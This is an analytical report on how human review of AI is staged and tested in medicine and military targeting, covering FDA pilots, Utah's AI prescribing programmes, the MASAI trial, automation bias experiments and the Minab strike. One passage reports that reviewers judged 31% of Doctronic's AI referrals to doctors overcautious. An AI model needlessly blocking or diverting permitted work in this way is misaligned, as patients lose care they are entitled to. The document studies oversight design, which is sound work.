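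TEMPO is also open to devices that don't use generative AI. Its first participant, in July, was the glucose sensor company Dexcom. By 21 August it had four participants, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of them, Cadence Solutions, has a tool that helps doctors and nurses adjust blood-pressure drugs. The tool would be at A1 or A2 on the Liu and Liu scale, depending on whether it prepares the orders. Another, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

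The pilot is meant for devices that, in the FDA's words, "do not present a potential for serious risk". That condition is hard to reconcile with how the other rankings would treat Limbic's product. The Forum's matrix puts software that treats a serious condition in category III. The FDA's own discussion paper gives reasons to rank patient-facing tools higher and to watch for long conversations in which the tool starts directing what a patient does. The FDA may have good grounds for its decision, such as limits on which patients can use the product. But hospitals would probably arrange different amounts of review for the same voice agent depending on whether they relied on the pilot's risk condition or the matrix.

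### From a rank to a level of review

The FDA's paper proposes that evidence should increase with risk, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it does not set the level of scrutiny for each region of its risk grid. It is also unclear how the grid corresponds to the three legal classes of device that the agency already uses. The autonomy scales, by contrast, describe a review arrangement exactly, but a level such as A2 only describes what a clinic does, not whether that was the right choice.

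Someone therefore has to connect the two. A hospital might decide that category III software may go no higher than A2, and that category I software may run at A3 with a monthly audit. A table of such rules would be useful, and to write it the hospital would have to state how many wrong doses it will accept to save a doctor's time, a choice that neither the Forum nor the FDA has made.

The table would also work only if different people classified the same software in the same way, and they could easily disagree. One doctor might call high blood pressure serious because it can lead to a stroke, while another might call it non-serious because a week's delay in treatment rarely matters. Software that recommends doses for it would be in category II for the first doctor and category I for the second.

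Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to measure agreement on their scale. This would take little work. Suppose two clinicians each classify the same 100 tools as A2 or A3, each puts 70 in A2, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, or about half of the possible improvement on chance. For the other 20 tools, whether the software counts as needing a doctor's approval for each order would depend on which clinician classified it.

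## How trials and pilots are used to reduce clinical review

A hospital can classify a tool to establish what its doctors check now, but to let them check less, it needs evidence that patients will not be harmed. In medicine, this evidence has come from trials with a pass mark, risk scores that direct doctors to the most likely problems, and staged releases in which doctors review less as results come in.

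### A pass mark fixed before the trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

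The FDA based its authorisation on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. Before the trial, the company and the FDA agreed that the system had to detect at least 85% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of people without it (its specificity).

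Sensitivity got the higher target because a missed case is the more dangerous error. The 85% target was also above what ophthalmologists had achieved in earlier studies. When they looked directly into the eye, they caught between about a third and three quarters of the disease that a detailed set of photographs revealed. Choosing 85% instead of 80% or 90% doesn't follow from that comparison and is partly a judgement about how much missed disease is tolerable.

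A specialist reading centre graded separate, wider photographs and scans of each patient's eyes, and the researchers compared the software's results with those grades. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (a sensitivity of 87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90%). Both figures beat their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below its target.

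At the same accuracy, a larger share of referrals would be false alarms in a clinic where fewer people are ill. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would catch about 87 of them and wrongly refer about 94 healthy people, so more than half of its referrals would be false alarms. It would also send the other 13 or so patients with the disease home for a year, which is tolerable only because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients come back.

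Results since then have been mostly good. A 2021 study, co-written by company staff, tested the system on images from 2,680 people in a screening programme in Valencia, Spain. The system caught every case that needed referral but also flagged about 18% of the people who did not need one. A 2024 randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues measured access to screening among 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, assigning them either to the AI examination during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. These patients were younger than the device's authorised age range, which starts at 22.

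That result strengthens the case for the device more than a few extra points of accuracy would, because even a perfect specialist can't detect disease in the 78% who never turn up. The comparison favours the device less if it extends to treatment, since only 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist. Neither study shows how much disease the system misses in ordinary American clinics. Patients given an all-clear are not normally examined again until the following year, so most missed cases go undetected until then.

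### Review matched to a risk score

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which commercial software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

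AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (338 against 262) and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, from ecancer, reports that the false-positive rate was no higher.

The workload figure follows almost directly from the design. The software's makers calibrated the scores so that each covers about a tenth of scans. If only scans that score 10 get a second reader, 100 women need about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. A more cautious service could also give a second reader to scans that score 9 and still cut readings by about 40%. The saving in reading time may differ, because a scan that scores 10 may well take longer to read than one that scores 2.

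In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due or within two years. Counting only the cancers found at screening could not show whether the single reader missed more. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial met its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the AI arm was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

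The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although several headlines reported a 12% cut. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the comparison group. With numbers that small, chance could explain the difference, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's more striking findings rest on even fewer cases. Interval cancers outside the slow-growing "luminal A" type were 27% lower with AI. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers.

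It is also unclear how much the additional detections helped. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer. Many of the other 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds should help to show how many cancers were of each kind.

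The main limit of MASAI as evidence about oversight is that a radiologist read every scan. The trial is strong evidence for dropping the second reader when the AI score is low, but it did not test dropping the first reader as well. It also tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0, in one country. A service that installs a later version has to either check or assume that a score of 9 still means what it meant in the trial.

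### Staged release in Utah

Utah's prescribing pilots began with much less evidence. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis 81% of the time and on treatment 99% of the time. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the state chose to collect the missing evidence during the pilot, while doctors still checked the system's work.

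Accounts of Doctronic's first 250 cases differ because Utah changed the rule. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its being titled a draft, requires a doctor to approve renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients in total. Under the later terms in the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the Office agrees.

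The new rule is clearly better, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills are poor evidence about blood thinners. But the groups may still be too broad. The formulary attached to the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. One class, "Inflammation/Pain", contains both hay fever tablets and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina over years of use. If the state uses those classes, the group could move to the next stage with hardly any hydroxychloroquine among its 250 renewals. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the test a little, since one person with three renewals counts three times.

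In a later pilot, Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions for acne creams. Utah added Nolla's pilot in October 2026, along with another for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
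|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Two doctors approve every prescription, for hundreds of cases |
| Pass mark for the next stage | Agreement rate measured, but no number in the signed terms | Over 98% agreement with doctors | At least 95% agreement, and no case in which the AI ignored a mandatory stop |
| Full or regular audit | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Every one of the next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly review by doctors |
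| Long-term audit | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage of the pilot as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every case in that stage.

All the pilots exclude controlled substances. Doctronic also left out every injectable drug, and Utah has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, from the original list of 192 drugs. Legion's system may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and Nolla's may not prescribe oral acne drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is close to the reasoning behind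 the rule for when review is worthwhile.

The rules for passing a case to a doctor also limit what the AI decides. Doctronic's system must pass a case on if it falls outside clinical guidelines, the patient's information conflicts, symptoms suggest the drug is causing a problem, or a national prescription network shows a newer dose than the one on the bottle. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. Legion's rules are easier to check because they list specific triggers: suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, and pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't state them.

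Results so far cover only the first stage. In the first five months, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. Reviewers considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor overcautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

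The 97% figure is inflated because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. The fairer figure is 91%, and neither would meet Legion's pass mark of more than 98%.

However, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a 98% pass mark requires more agreement than two doctors usually reach. Legion might still reach it, because its list of drugs is short and its patients are stable. But a company could also reach it with lenient reviewers, so agreement is a weak test unless independent doctors review the cases before seeing the AI's answer.

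The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported serious harm after about three months, and that Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) justified not suspending the pilot on the grounds that doctors were reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later stages.

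Doctors' organisations object that agreement rates measure the wrong thing. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board warns that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The pilot's figures can't settle this, because reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not know there was a reason to disagree. To test the objection, doctors could interview a random sample of patients themselves and compare their decisions with the AI's. However, many doctors now renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

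Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged design itself because it makes human review episodic instead of continuous. The design is intended to do this, and whether that is a fault depends on what the early stages can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose doctors check n renewals and find none wrong. The true error rate p could still be above zero, because a run of n correct renewals has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

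(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced many doctors to it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors that this allows in a million renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
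| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect first stage in Utah would therefore be decent evidence that the AI is wrong less than one time in fifty, but almost no evidence about rare, serious harm. A system that seriously hurt one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of completing 250 cases without seriously hurting anyone, and a 29% chance of doing so over all 1,250 cases in Utah's first two stages.

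A trial proves less if its pass mark allows some disagreement between the AI and doctors. Legion's system could disagree with doctors in four of its first 250 cases and still score above 98%, and the upper limit on its true disagreement rate would then be about 3.6%. That rate may be acceptable, since most disagreements are harmless. A better rule would count dangerous disagreements separately. Nolla's terms do this by requiring that the AI never ignore a mandatory stop.

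Measuring a rare harm directly takes a very large trial. In MASAI, interval cancers affected fewer than two women in 1,000, so the trial recruited more than 100,000 women to observe about 175 cases. Even then, its results were consistent with either a moderate benefit or a small harm. Nobody will run a trial of that size for each of 190 drugs, which strengthens the case for excluding the most dangerous ones or shortening their supplies.

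The rule of three also depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a pilot, including that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 250 cases with no recorded errors is 2%, not 1.2%.

Using pilot results to reduce review also assumes that the system stays the same. After reviewers called some referrals overcautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be the right response, but the cases collected before the change would then come from a different system. The additional approvals would also be in cases the AI had been least sure about. A strict state would restart the count of cases after such a change, at least for the kinds of case it affects.

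The mix of patients also has to stay the same for a pilot's results to keep applying. People who try an AI system in the first months of a pilot may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with computers than those who come later.

Monthly samples can miss rare harms. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals in a month and makes ten dangerous mistakes. Doctors who read a random 10% have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten, and with a 5% sample the chance is 60%. Samples work well for detecting an increase in a common type of error. For rare harms, a clinic depends on reports from patients and pharmacists, and on how it responds to them. In the Nolla pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's agreement relies instead on the state's general power to change or end the pilot. Nolla's rule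 is safer because full review resumes automatically, without anyone having to argue for it first.

### How far the method carries over to weapons

Armed forces could borrow all of these methods, but the statistics alone would make them less useful. If analysts checked 3,000 of an AI system's proposed targets and found none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Over 13,000 targets, as in the Iran war, that would mean up to 13 wrong strikes. If they checked only 250 and found none wrong, there could be up to 156. Live firings are also far scarcer than prescriptions, and after 20 perfect test shots the true error rate could still be about 14%.

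Simulation can supply thousands more cases, but the rule of three holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Once the enemy disguises launchers as buses, an error-free record in earlier tests is weak evidence about the current error rate, however many cases were tested. US policy requires new reviews for substantially changed weapons, but these address only part of this problem.

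Unknown outcomes are probably the harder obstacle for the military. The MASAI trial worked because Swedish doctors eventually diagnose missed cancers and record them. After a strike, the people who could report an error may be dead or behind enemy lines, and the military may not publish what it finds. An army that counts only confirmed errors could record none even if its error rate is high.

Utah uses agreement with human experts as a substitute for outcomes. In defence, this would work poorly if the experts had the same outdated information as the AI, as reviewers may have had at Minab. A useful comparison would need a new photograph of each site in a random sample.

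Some features of the clinical designs would still help armies. An army could keep separate counts for each type of target, region and weather, as Utah does for groups of drugs, so that success against radars in a desert did not lead to lighter review of trucks in a city. It could use a risk score to send proposed targets near homes or schools to a second team of analysts, as long as the first team still examined all the others. It could also return to full review automatically after any credible report of civilian deaths, without waiting to finish its own investigation.

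Missile defence has faster feedback but too few cases to show that an error rate is very low. Even if an automatic system had handled all of the US Navy's 400 or so Red Sea engagements without hitting a friendly aircraft, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.75%, or one engagement in 130.

Of all military tasks, maintenance forecasting is the best suited to the clinical method of trials and pilots. No adversary is adapting to hide the faults, fleets are large, and a mechanic can check a forecast by opening the gearbox. An air force could decide in advance how many missed faults are acceptable, then run the software for a year alongside its normal inspections without acting on the forecasts. If the software met that limit, the air force could lengthen the interval between inspections for one part at a time.

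## Whether human review catches the errors it is meant to catch

Human approval protects patients and civilians only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong and stops it. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing doubted that approval alone gives people control over military AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Evidence from both sectors supports this doubt, though most of it comes from a few accidents and from experiments with test cases.

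A reviewer needs time to look, information that doesn't come from the AI or its database, the skill to recognise an error, a workload that leaves some attention for each case, and the freedom to refuse. A shortage of any one can make review ineffective, even when the others are adequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the available information would reveal 60% of the AI's errors, and that the reviewer has the time and attention to examine it properly in 70% of cases. The reviewer then recognises 80% of the errors examined and acts on 90% of those recognised. Review would stop 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 30%, of errors, which is the value of d in the rule for when review is worthwhile. Perfect skill would raise this only to 38%, while complete information would raise it to 50%, so more training may help less than better information.

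### Short checks: Patriot and Lavender

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the battery's identification signal. The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little means of asking anyone else what was in the sky. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

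Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, which went uncorrected because the organisation habitually defaulted to automatic settings. A hasty correction after the first accident did not prevent the second. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, so that a person would have to intervene before a launch. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The computer was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired.

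Reviewers can also make mistakes by rejecting correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. To avoid both errors, a reviewer has to judge when to trust the system, which is hard to do in a minute.

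The evidence on Israel's Lavender system is much weaker, because it concerns how long people spent reviewing each target, and nobody has published a record of that. Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the same report, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten markings was wrong.

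The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In a footnote citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the accounts of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the system's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

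The footnote sets one newspaper's sources against another's, so it doesn't settle the matter. The two accounts could also both be true, since a commander who accepts a low level of confidence has little reason to give analysts long to check, and practice may have varied between units and months. If the 20-second check did happen, what analysts checked was as much of a problem as how little time they spent. Checking that a target is a man will catch the system's mistakes when it selects a woman, but not when it confuses a male police officer or rescue worker with a fighter, which officers told +972 it sometimes did.

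### What is known about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is the most closely studied failure of review in the Iran war, but the Pentagon still had not released its findings nine months later, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of what the public knows about the internal process comes from unnamed officials. The table separates their accounts from what has firmer support.

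| | Well supported | Reported by unnamed sources, or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Satellite images show that a fence had separated the building from the naval base by 2016, and that it later had play areas and brightly painted walls. Several news organisations report that US targeting data still listed it as military. | An analyst's 2019 note of the change never reached the target database. Investigators did not know at first who should have caught the error. |
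| Human approval | US doctrine leaves the decision to strike with a commander, and no account describes a weapon choosing the school by itself. | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data to save time. Nobody has established whether they ordered an optional check of the intelligence. |
| AI | US forces used Maven widely in the opening strikes. | Officials in March thought new technology an unlikely cause. By September, investigators reportedly counted over-reliance on AI among several causes. |

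In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings. Officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the school a military target. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them with imagery from a separate agency. The military therefore already had a procedure for checking the data independently, and it was unclear why nobody had followed it. Officials told the newspaper that the cause was probably ordinary human error.

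Later reports give AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation, which reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings, which also listed old images, staff cuts and flawed intelligence as causes.

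The March and September accounts don't really conflict. Software that plays no part in choosing a wrong target can still contribute to the error if people stop checking because they think the software checks for them. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Following bad advice is an error of commission, and it is unclear whether Maven also gave bad advice about Minab. Accounts differ even on the general role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder describes it as suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets.

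Bloomberg's account and CNN's are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources described commanders ignoring warnings about old data, whereas Bloomberg described staff waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the alerts covered only the age of a record and staff expected the software to detect that this one was wrong. If the software failed to flag the problem, it needs better checks, and Erfan reports that Palantir has since added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. But if commanders overrode warnings because they were in a hurry, they would probably have overridden another one too. They would have needed a rule that keeps a target with expired data off the list until somebody renews the data.

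More time might not have been enough to save the school. The base was probably a "deliberate" target, which planners choose well in advance. Semafor reports that people normally review such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Decoder reports that reviewers had looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody had updated the database.

Workload may still have mattered. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier exercise with Maven in which 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, without breaks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Central Command had also cut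 its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

Reviewers improve by finding out what they missed, and here too the process seems to have failed. After a notable strike, analysts almost always carry out a three-stage damage assessment. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites three sources who said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, which examines all the intelligence about the site. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes. A US official replied that a fuller independent investigation had replaced the third stage. That is a fair reason to skip the third stage, but it doesn't explain why officers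 choosing the next targets couldn't see what investigators had learned.

### Who trusts the machine too much

Accidents are poor evidence of how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the approvals that went well. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and asked participants how much they knew about, had used and trusted AI.

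People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to feel confident but not enough to see what they are missing. General trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

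This complicates plans to fix weak review with a short course on AI, because a course could move a sceptical officer into the group that trusts the system too much. The survey can't show that this would happen, since it compared people with different amounts of knowledge and did not teach anyone. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to perform this task differently.

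In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely to misjudge the advice and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

That result is encouraging, but the survey conditions were very different from those in a targeting cell. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The academy's theme that year was "The Human and the Machine", so these cadets had probably heard more than most officers about the dangers of trusting software. They may also know more about aircraft. The result can't show whether an officer would resist bad advice late in a night shift, after reviewing dozens of targets. Horowitz, a co-author of both experiments, was also responsible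 for the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, though nothing in the studies' design suggests that this affected the results.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Clinical experiments have tested the weakness more directly by giving professionals advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of suspicion. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram, made 12 of the suggestions wrong, and presented them all as the output of an AI system.

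| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the wrongly labelled images. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care. On the other hand, the suggestions were wrong often enough to make a reader suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A better AI system may therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

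Language models produce the same effect, and they also give reasons for their advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Every doctor had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and newer models make fewer mistakes, but the result is evidence against relying on training as the main safeguard.

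Explanations of an AI's answer may not help reviewers much either. In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell to 62% with a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was 64%. These explanations were crude, and a tool that cites the right guideline gives a doctor more to check. Still, the FDA exempts some decision-support software from its device rules because a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and in this experiment showing clinicians a basis restored only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of lost accuracy.

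These experiments also leave out the consequences a doctor faces for overriding an AI. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring a worried patient and perhaps facing a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. A doctor can therefore be fairly sure that the AI is wrong and still have good personal reasons to go along with it. The vignette results could overstate how often doctors in clinics override mistaken AI advice, although a real patient also gives a doctor more information than a written case does.

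### Losing the skill to review

Review also weakens if reviewers stop practising the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

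The drop may well be partly because the doctors had come to rely on the software to draw their eyes to growths, but the study was observational. After AI was introduced, examinations *with* it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. AI would normally raise detection, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients or how rushed the doctors were. Three months is also very quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then tested all of them without it would be much more convincing.

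The armed forces have a related shortage of targeting staff that began before Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the jobs. An army that buys software to make up for a shortage of analysts could have too few of them to check it.

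### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The obvious way to keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer is to ask for their own first. Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that committing to an answer makes people less willing to reconsider as well as more independent.

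*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), a larger trial, found no clear advantage to having either the AI or the clinician give an opinion first. Seventy clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model. Accuracy averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 75% using conventional resources. But the AI alone scored 90%, so there were few errors to catch, and the result is weak evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Having a person judge the case before seeing the AI's opinion is probably worthwhile where AI errors are dangerous and a missed one cannot be undone. For example, a targeting cell could give an analyst a recent, unlabelled photograph of the site and ask what the building is.

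Planting known errors in reviewers' work has better support, partly because it measures how often reviewers miss errors as well as reducing those misses. Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to the normal workflow of a breast clinic, where real cancers are uncommon, and radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a test set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Accuracy measured in a training session can therefore be much higher than accuracy in normal work. In experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced later misses, though volunteers also raised more false alarms.

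A clinic could apply this to prescription renewals by inserting faulty drafts into a doctor's queue and blocking any the doctor approves from reaching the pharmacy. Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 planted errors, or roughly two a week for a year. That is little work to measure the rate on which the whole case for review depends. Armies could do the same with fictional targets, provided that a separate system makes it impossible to launch at them. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every fake is a renewal at ten times the normal dose, doctors will become good at spotting absurd doses, and the measured rate will overstate their ability to notice a subtle drug interaction.

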